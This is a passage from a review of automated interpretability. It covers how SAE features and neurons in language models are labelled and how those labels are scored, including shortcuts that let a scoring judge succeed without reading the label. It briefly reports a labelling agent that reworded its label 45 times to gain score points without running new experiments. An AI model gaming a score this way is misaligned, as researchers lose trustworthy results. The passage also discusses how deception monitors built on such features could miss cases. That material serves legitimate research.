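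Random passages also make weak tests. Few of them mention video, so the labels "video" and "recorded evidence" would both correctly predict that the feature is inactive on nearly all of them. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. These close counterexamples exposed biases in existing labelling methods, whose labels tended to be too broad. Ma and colleagues also improved the labels by building them from separate components, which suits features that respond to more than one thing, and by refining them through a branching series of revisions.

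The most recent systems are agents, meaning language models that choose and run their own experiments. One is SAGE, by Han and colleagues (2026), which repeatedly proposes a label, tests it and refines it. Parkhamchuk and Payne built another, which can look up passages at different levels of activation, write new sentences and measure the feature's strength on them, steer the model with the feature, score a draft label, and save notes. The most useful tool was the one for testing hypotheses, which has a mode for writing sentences meant to disprove the current label. Delphi had labelled one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television.

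In several runs, the agent also found a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one. On another feature, it tested four theories in five rounds and then reworded its label 45 times to gain 2 points, without running any more experiments. Labelling each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70, so labelling a million would cost between $390,000 and $1.7 million. For now, agents make more sense for the features that matter most to an investigation than for a whole dictionary.

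### Labels from the writing direction

The methods so far label a feature by the inputs that activate it. But a feature also adds its writing direction to the activation, which can change the model's next output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argued in 2025 that labels based on inputs can miss these effects. To find them, a researcher can apply the model's final linear map to the writing direction. This scores every item in the vocabulary and shows which words the feature makes more likely. The researcher can also steer the model with the feature and compare the result with the output without steering.

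A human expert labelled one of Parkhamchuk and Payne's features as predicting that the next token would be related to applications. Text about almost anything can precede such a token, so a description of the inputs is likely to miss what the feature does, and Delphi's label described only input patterns. About 15% of the features they examined were of this kind, and the automated methods mislabelled all of them. The Delphi paper includes a partial remedy called intervention scoring, which rates a label by how the output changes when researchers intervene on the feature. It could explain features that the other scores missed.

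Meng and colleagues label a feature from its writing direction alone, without any example texts. They give a language model a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, and at one layer they add the direction to the activations at several positions in that prompt:

h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length one, n̄ is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α is normally 0.2. If the activations have an average length of 50, the added vector has length 10. Meng and colleagues then train the later layers to produce the feature's label. They leave the earlier layers unchanged so that the direction still means what it meant in the original model. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with automatically written labels. A language model filters out the poorly supported labels before training.

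The best version was a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, trained on 48,000 labelled features. On 1,000 new features that met the same quality standard, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% before this training. Training on only 1,500 features gave 36.4% agreement, which suggests that the model could already interpret much of the information in the directions and mainly had to learn how to describe it. Without further training, the same model reached 64.4% agreement on a smaller dictionary from the same layer. When Meng and colleagues added two directions together, one labelled "river names and descriptions" and the other "overflowing", the model's answer was "river overflow".

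The experiments don't establish that this method gets past superficial labels that describe only what some texts have in common, although Meng and colleagues present it as a way to do so. The training labels were guesses from top-activating examples, so a model that learned them perfectly would also learn their mistakes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't prove a label correct. When the two differ, the new label may be the better one. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model labelled it "forever", the word that consistently activated it most. But Meng and colleagues selected that case and did not measure how often the new labels are better. The method's clearer benefit is that labelling another feature takes one short prompt instead of a search through millions of tokens.

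### An agent, a pipeline and human experts

If better experiments produce better labels, an agent should beat a pipeline that only reads examples, and human experts with the same tools should do at least as well. In 2026 Parkhamchuk and Payne compared all three on 27 features from the Gemma-2-2B SAE. The experts were interpretability researchers who used Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fairly cheap language model, wrote the automated labels and did the scoring. Each label received three scores, for how well it predicted which passages activate the feature (detection), how well it predicted which tokens do (fuzzing), and how closely it matched the activating texts in a vector representation of meaning (embedding).

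| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne's headline scores are 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. These overstate the gap, because the experts' score is for detection alone, while the other two are averages of three scores. The experts' average was 68%, still last by a wide margin, and they had the best label for only one of the 27 features. The agent and Delphi had the best label for 13 each, so the 2-point difference between them means little.

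Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features themselves limit the scores, because many have no clean meaning that fits in a sentence, so extra investigation can't produce a label that predicts them well. They call the evidence for this weak. The best evidence is that scores fell as features became less tied to a single word. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% when one word accounted for at least half of a feature's total activation, and 76.7% when no word accounted for even a tenth.

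The experts' low scores seem more likely to come from scoring that rewards short, broad labels than from a ceiling on the features. A ceiling would not explain why the experts' labels scored so much worse than Delphi's on the same features. The experts had tried to cover edge cases, state the feature's effect on the output and give exact boundaries. This made their labels better by Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria, but the scoring model handled such labels badly. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The agent's behaviour fits this explanation too. Its labels became more like Delphi's as its developers refined its instructions, and it rarely used the steering tool, which did not improve its score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept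 the highest-scoring result beat both systems.

### Neurons or learned dictionaries?

Everything above assumes that researchers need a learned dictionary before they can start labelling. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that they mostly don't. It claims that superposition was a misdiagnosis and that researchers can describe what most neurons do if they study them with good enough tools. Cammarata started the OpenAI project that labelled neurons with GPT-4 and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

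Cammarata and Chris Olah once found a circuit in InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first studied polysemantic neurons closely. A car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape that they share.

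Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the original's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of the new version's were. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated concepts. This is good evidence that InceptionV1's neurons did not have to be so hard to interpret. It also weakens the case that image classifiers store more properties than they have dimensions, although Elhage and colleagues' small networks did.

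Cammarata's figures for language models are estimates from preliminary audits. Neurons in many current models can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". In the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated responses turned out to be offshoots of the main one. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" began to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to the *Titanic*, and some of its stray activations occurred where the next word was "boat".

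Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. An imaginative reader can connect almost any two things after seeing them, so a plausible chain of associations is not enough to show that a neuron has one job. The description also has to predict what the neuron will do on new text.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions this way. Agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Other models used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. These results are far better than those of 2023, and they make it hard to argue that neurons generally can't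 be described. But random text is the easy comparison that Ma and colleagues criticised, so many of the labels could be too broad despite the 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on whether one labels the inputs that activate it or its effect on the output. Each neuron writes a single fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program. The two inputs have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output, since the program is called John the Ripper. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John. In the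 cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions.

Most of the criticism concerns how much these findings change. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that over 99.99% of what happens inside leading models is still not understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. None of the three defended dictionaries in the reported remarks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but notes that nobody knows whether it applies to commercial models with undisclosed architectures.

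Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of their model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The most detailed reply, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, a full account of one token in a large model would therefore be too long for anyone to read. The result doesn't show that any single neuron is hard to label, and inneratom-ai plans to study that separately.

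SAEs give much shorter accounts because typically only tens or hundreds of features are active in a layer at a time. The Delphi paper also found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons, even after keeping only the most active neurons. This is the best direct evidence for SAEs, though it predates the labelling agents and output-based labels that have improved the case for neurons. A fair rerun would use the same labelling agent on both the neurons and the features of a current model, and test all the labels on close counterexamples.

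The shorter account is less accurate. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations at a single layer with an SAE's copy usually makes a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who has worked on SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed, but replied that how well the features can be explained also matters. Nanda guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons, which need no additional training, usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods.

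The two sides may be partly right about different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but not among the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, researchers could often label neurons directly, but they would still need learned directions to describe the residual stream, which has no natural axes. They would have to guess, test and revise both kinds of label in the same way.

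## How are labels scored, and what does a high score show?

Parkhamchuk and Payne scored their labels by asking a language model, the judge, to predict from the label alone where the feature would be active. Most common scores work roughly this way. A low score can mean that the label is wrong, that the feature has no clear meaning, or that the judge misapplied a good label, which is probably what happened with the experts' labels. A high score is also ambiguous, because the judge may have had easier ways to find the right answers than using the label.

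### Turning predictions into a score

The oldest method is simulation, which Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2's neurons. A language model reads the label and predicts the activation at every token in a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions s:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are averages, and the sums run over every token in every passage. Suppose a feature's activations on "They watched the video" are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the model predicts 0, 3, 0 and 5. The correlation is 24/√(48 × 18), or about 0.82. Doubling all the predictions wouldn't change the correlation, so simulation tests whether the label predicts where the feature is stronger, not how strong it gets.

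Predicting every token is expensive, so many researchers now use yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judge reads a passage and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the scoring code marks some of the tokens, and the judge answers whether the marked tokens are what the label describes. The purpose of fuzzing is to test whether the label fits the particular words that activate the feature, not just the passages around them. A common way to report either result is

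balanced accuracy = ½ × (sensitivity + specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of activating passages on which the judge correctly answers yes, and specificity is the share of other passages on which it correctly answers no. Guessing scores 0.5. Some studies report AUROC instead.

Intervention scoring tests the label against the feature's effect on the output. Researchers steer the model with the feature and measure how well the label matches the change. One way to express this as a number is

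log P(label | steered text) − log P(label | ordinary text)

where P is the probability that a judge gives the label after reading the model's output. If the judge gives "apologies" a probability of 0.02 after the ordinary text and 0.08 after the steered text, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. Unlike the other scores, this one can reward a label for describing what a feature does instead of what activates it.

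### When the feature is rare

Balanced accuracy gives activating and non-activating passages equal weight, although most features are inactive on nearly all text. Suppose a feature is active on 1 passage in 1,000, and its label has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The balanced accuracy is high, at 0.925. But in 100,000 passages, the label correctly picks out 90 of the 100 that activate the feature and wrongly picks out 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 passages.

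| Specificity | Balanced accuracy | True cases | False cases | Share of picked passages that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.925 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 0.945 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 99.9% | 0.950 | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Cutting the false cases by a factor of 50 raises the score by only 0.025, and the usual tests are too small to detect such differences. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested each label on 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. A label with 99% specificity would produce no false positives in about 60% of such tests, and would then look as specific as a perfect label.

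How much this matters depends on the use. In the first row, the label fits 90% of the passages that activate the feature, so a researcher who sees the feature active can be fairly confident that the concept is present. But the feature is inactive on most passages that fit the label. If the label were "deception", and the judge were right about which passages were deceptive, a monitor that relied on this feature would miss about 98% of them.

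### Scoring a feature with no label

A label's score depends on both how good the label is and how clear the feature is. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, measure the feature's clarity separately. They count a feature as interpretable if people can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if nobody can put the difference into words.

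Paulo and Belrose's main test is intruder detection. The judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the fifth. The four have their active tokens highlighted, and the intruder has about as many random tokens highlighted. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They took the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model and were right 64% of the time, or 78% when the passages came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs and were mostly a little lower, which suggests Claude was not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

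The test can also show whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. In this version, all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. If strength made no difference to the meaning, the judge would do no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B picked out one of the weakest passages among the strongest ones 51% of the time, but a strong passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time. This suggests that the strong passages share a pattern that many of the weak ones lack, which fits Parkhamchuk and Payne's observation that weaker activations are noisier.

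A cheaper test, example embedding, uses a small model that turns each passage into a vector. For a new passage, it calculates

Δ = average cosine with passages of its own kind − average cosine with passages of the other kind

where the two kinds are activating and non-activating. If Δ is usually positive, the activating passages resemble each other. Standard embedding models did badly at this, so Paulo and Belrose trained one on about 300 features that had already scored above 0.7 on both detection and fuzzing. The cheaper test therefore depends partly on the label-based scores that it is supposed to replace.

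When the judge isn't given a label, a high score shows that the activating passages have something recognisable in common, but not what it is. The intruders are passages that activate other features, so most will be about unrelated subjects, and a judge could spot them whether the real pattern was "video" or "recorded evidence".

### Right answers without the label

If a judge can find the right answers without reading the label, the score may be a poor measure of the label's quality. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such shortcuts with simple rules that ignore both the label and the words of the passage. The rules use only how the test was put together, such as how many tokens are marked and where.

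The main experiment used 1,001 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, for 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. The language models that had judged these tests, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that only counted the marked tokens reached 0.969.

The cause is a mismatch in the scoring code. In an activating passage, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. A non-activating passage has no active tokens, so the code marks random ones. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up, and this average counts tokens too weak to be marked there. Suppose each activating passage has three active tokens, with strengths 10, 4 and 1. The code marks two of them, but it marks three tokens in every non-activating passage. Anyone who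 answers no whenever there are three marks will get everything right. In the real tests, non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

Chen's rule has an advantage over the judges because it is given the number of marks in each non-activating passage. A rule without this information, which is to answer yes whenever a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the test, scored 0.905. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, so he fixed it before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against the judges' 0.844. On 27 tests from Gemma-2-2B, the rule with the extra information scored 0.981 against 0.794, but the result for the rule without it was too uncertain to show an advantage.

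Other tests have different shortcuts. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all the others gives an average simulation score of 0.732. The current version of Delphi always marks the same position in non-activating passages, and a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. OpenAI's simulation tests for GPT-2 XL neurons mix passages that activate the neuron strongly with random ones. Predicting a passage's true average activation for every token in it scores 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's real predictions. GPT-4 had no access to those averages, but the comparison shows how high a prediction can score by telling passages apart without identifying which words are active.

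Chen proposes a control with shuffled labels. Let B be the best score that any of a fixed set of label-free rules achieves on the same test. The judge's score counts as evidence about the label only if

score with the real label > B, and score with a shuffled label ≤ B

A shuffled label comes from another feature. If the judge is relying on a shortcut, it should score nearly as well with a shuffled label as with the right one. If the judge scores below B even with the right label, a rule that uses no information about the feature would have scored higher.

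To show that a judge can pass, Chen cut new 64-token passages in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The rule that predicts the middle token now scored 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, averaged a simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were clearly using the labels. Llama's margin over B is less secure, because a prediction from each passage's true average would still score 0.166.

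The study doesn't show that the original judges used the shortcuts. When Chen gave the non-activating passages the same patterns of marks as the activating ones, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original judges, changed by only 0.001, so it must have been getting its answers some other way. Gemini was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage if the middle token was unmarked. This is consistent with Gemini using the position of the marks, but such passages may simply be harder to judge.

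The study also does not show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. Jev gave 44 of 49 features higher scores on the original passages than on the new ones, but ranked the features in a similar order on both (correlation 0.73). A follow-up experiment suggests that the original passages scored higher because they were shorter, not because they were centred. The similar order is only weak reassurance, because nobody yet knows whether the test for damaged rankings would detect a real reordering. Chen checked the test by planting an artificial cue. With the cue on half the features, the test did not detect it in any of 200 attempts, but the cue had raised the scores while barely changing the order.

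### Random networks and random directions

A high score may show less about the network than it seems to, even when the judge used the label to earn it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version was the model before any training. In another, they replaced every weight with a random number, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. A third kept the trained vectors for individual tokens and randomised everything else.

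Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also included a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no word could be recognised across passages, and its scores were near chance.

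A random network can't understand a sentence, but it still tends to produce similar activations for the same word, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction for that word. In one untrained model, a feature's strongest activations were all on "papers", in passages about sandpaper, student essays and vehicle documents. A label that mentions the word "papers" is correct and deserves a high score, but the score doesn't show that the network learned anything about papers.

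Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature depended on single words with the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on each distinct token, among the passages used to label it. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and accurate labels. In the random models, features that responded to many different tokens usually had poor labels. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a feature for a long list of unrelated words would also score highly, but it reveals a difference that the average label score hides.

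Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their best-known comparison, on Gemma-2-2B, the labels of an ordinary SAE had an average detection accuracy of 0.90. Those of an SAE whose writing directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.88. They conclude that high scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

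This comparison is weaker than it seems. The writing directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but they could still move far toward a concept. If r is a random direction and c is a perpendicular concept direction, 0.8r + 0.6c meets the condition and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. More importantly, detection tests when a feature is active, which depends on its *reading* direction, and training could change that direction freely.

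When Korznikov and colleagues froze the reading directions at random values, only about 30% of the sampled features scored above 0.7. On average, then, detection scores distinguish learned reading directions from random ones. They are less useful for judging an individual feature. The dictionary had 73,728 features, so if the sample was typical, about 22,000 of them would score above 0.7 even though their reading directions were never trained.

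Defenders of the metrics mostly accept these results but dispute their implications. According to one participant in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks were among those who accepted the random-network findings but thought the labelling and scoring pipeline partly explained them. Heap and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from earlier work in which label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and from other work in which SAEs extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Neither Heap's group nor Korznikov's claims that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. A high score can correctly indicate that a label predicts when a feature is active without showing that the network learned the feature.

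### Would the same feature score well again?

A score is also less useful if it changes when researchers repeat the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored features from two language models while changing the body of text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the labels. For every kind of score they tested, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

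They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If features' typical scores have a variance of 0.01, but repeating the test on one feature gives scores with a variance of 0.04, the ICC is 0.2, and most of the difference between two features' scores is noise. Values below 0.5 count as poor. Across random draws, the ICC was about 0 for simulation, 0.07 to 0.18 for detection, and 0.16 to 0.35 for fuzzing. Rewording the labels had little effect on simulation and detection, but the ICC for fuzzing was only about 0.25, even though the paraphrases were meant to keep the same meaning.

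The average score can stay stable while the ranking of individual features changes. On the smaller model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, but the ten best-scoring features under one random draw overlapped with the ten best under another only about as often as chance would predict. Some changes between bodies of text are legitimate, because a feature for computer code may have little to respond to in Wikipedia, but that can't explain differences between draws from the same text. Even a repeatable score can reflect a shortcut because, as Chen points out, a cue that is present in every version of a test adds no variation between them.

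Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found related problems in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He advises against using two of its metrics because they are too unreliable. Scores on the others varied more than researchers had assumed when he repeated the tests on the same SAE.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers report the text, the method of choosing examples, the number of draws, the labelling model and at least one measure of stability. Repeating the draw is the cheapest check, and averaging over draws also reduces the noise. If the errors are independent, raising an ICC of 0.18 to 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability, would take about 14 draws per feature. That may be too expensive for a whole dictionary, but it is feasible for a few features on which an important conclusion depends.

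## In what ways are labels wrong?

Labels can be wrong in several ways that a single score doesn't distinguish. These errors need different remedies, such as more varied text, a more precise label, or a different feature.

### A different pattern in every corpus

Researchers usually guess a label from the top-activating examples in one body of text, but the top examples for the same neuron can follow a different pattern in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences for the same neuron began with a date and described an event, and the top sentences from a sample of novels described people taking things out of a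 pocket or a briefcase.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, and in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets whose activations lay furthest along a random direction. Across four bodies of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

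The same direction can get different labels in different corpora, largely because of how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Suppose the direction is (1, 0), questions about songs lie near (5, 4), dated events lie near (5, −4), and all other sentences have a first entry below 5. Questions about songs will rank highest in a corpus of questions, and dated events will rank highest in an encyclopedia, although the direction represents neither. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One averaged 0.56 patterns per set of sentences and another averaged 1.6.

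Some directions keep the same meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the text in each of four corpora into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. The count rose or fell steadily with activation for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs in a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance. The exact figures may not hold for newer models or SAE features, but the same remedy applies to them, which is to check a label on top-activating examples from several kinds of text.

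### Too broad, too narrow, or only part of a mixture

A label is too broad if it covers things that don't activate the feature, and too narrow if it leaves out things that do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested for both errors in 300 of the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All 300 had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%.

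To test for excessive breadth, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each one in a sentence. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of them (the label's precision). To test for excessive narrowness, the researchers searched a large corpus for words and phrases that activated the neuron, and the language model judged whether each one fitted the label. On average, 50% did (the label's recall). The usual way to combine the two is

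F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the average F1 was 0.56. The test is somewhat harsh, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak.

Simulation had missed many of these errors partly because it used only five random passages for each neuron, and so few will rarely expose a label that is too broad.

The label "days of the week" was both too narrow and too broad for one neuron. The neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it was inactive on some names of days, none of which followed "on". Another neuron, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on words like "drastic" and "enormous", so a wider label about the size of a change would fit better. Huang and colleagues checked 100 labels by hand and found at least six errors involving opposites.

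Widening would not have fixed most of the labels that were too narrow, because the neuron also responded to something unrelated. Huang and colleagues list 20 words that activated a neuron labelled "color-related words". Only five are colours, and seven others ("north", "south", "central", "San", "Los", "Phoenix" and "Hawaii") look more like parts of place names. An accurate label would have to list each of the unrelated things the neuron responds to. Ma and colleagues' labels can do this because they consist of separate components.

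Vague wording makes all these errors harder to detect. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron is labelled "mentions of pizza and related food items" but doesn't activate on "lasagne", it is unclear whether that is evidence against the label.

### Inactive where the concept is present

SAEs with larger dictionaries often divide a concept among several narrower features, which is called splitting. A feature for mathematics may split into separate features for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. This split causes few problems because both features are easy to find and label.

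They also found a more troublesome kind of splitting, which they named absorption. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a narrower feature for that word was active instead. When the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter and removed the narrower feature's contribution, the model's preference for S fell sharply. Removing that contribution had no significant effect when they left in place the part of the feature's writing direction that pointed towards "starts with S". The narrower feature had therefore been supplying the information about the first letter.

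The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" lies along (1, 0) and everything else about "short" lies along (0, 1). Then "short" has the activation (1, 1), and other words that start with S have (1, 0). Two separate features would rebuild (1, 1) with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature with the writing direction (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. The general S feature must then be inactive on "short". Training can achieve this by giving the S feature the reading direction (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the other S words and 0 with "short".

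An SAE can activate fewer features in the same way whenever one concept always comes with another. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented properties. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their estimates are probably too low, because they counted only cases where a single other feature clearly took over and the main feature was completely inactive.

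An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes the same point. First letters are easy to check against a word list, but there is no such list for deception. A feature for insurance fraud could absorb "deception" in the same way, and a monitor that relied on the general deception feature would then miss insurance fraud. For first letters, ordinary linear probes did better than the features of every SAE tested.

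### Labels that hold mainly in familiar languages

Most labels come from examples in whatever languages dominate the text, usually English. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether labels hold in other languages using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so two versions of a sentence can have the same words and differ only in script.

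Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Each had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected where necessary, and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison. The model Gemma-3-27B processed all 3,600 texts, and Karne recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each. The overlap between two texts is

overlap = features active on both / features active on at least one

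If two sentences each activate 20 features and 10 of these are the same, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for English sentences and unrelated Russian ones. Versions of a Serbian sentence that differed only in script had an overlap of 0.73. Many features therefore respond to meaning in more than one language.

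To test the labels, Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels on Neuronpedia described content instead of grammar or spelling. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the feature was inactive.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
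|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian text about four times as often as on English paraphrases, and they failed on Cyrillic Serbian 1.35 times as often as on Latin-script Serbian. At layer 16, there was no clear difference between the scripts. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

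Karne points out that the fourfold difference is an upper bound, because a feature had to be active on both the English and Russian versions to be selected. The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem, since selecting features with Russian text should, if anything, have favoured Cyrillic. The model splits Serbian into slightly more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin script, but this explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

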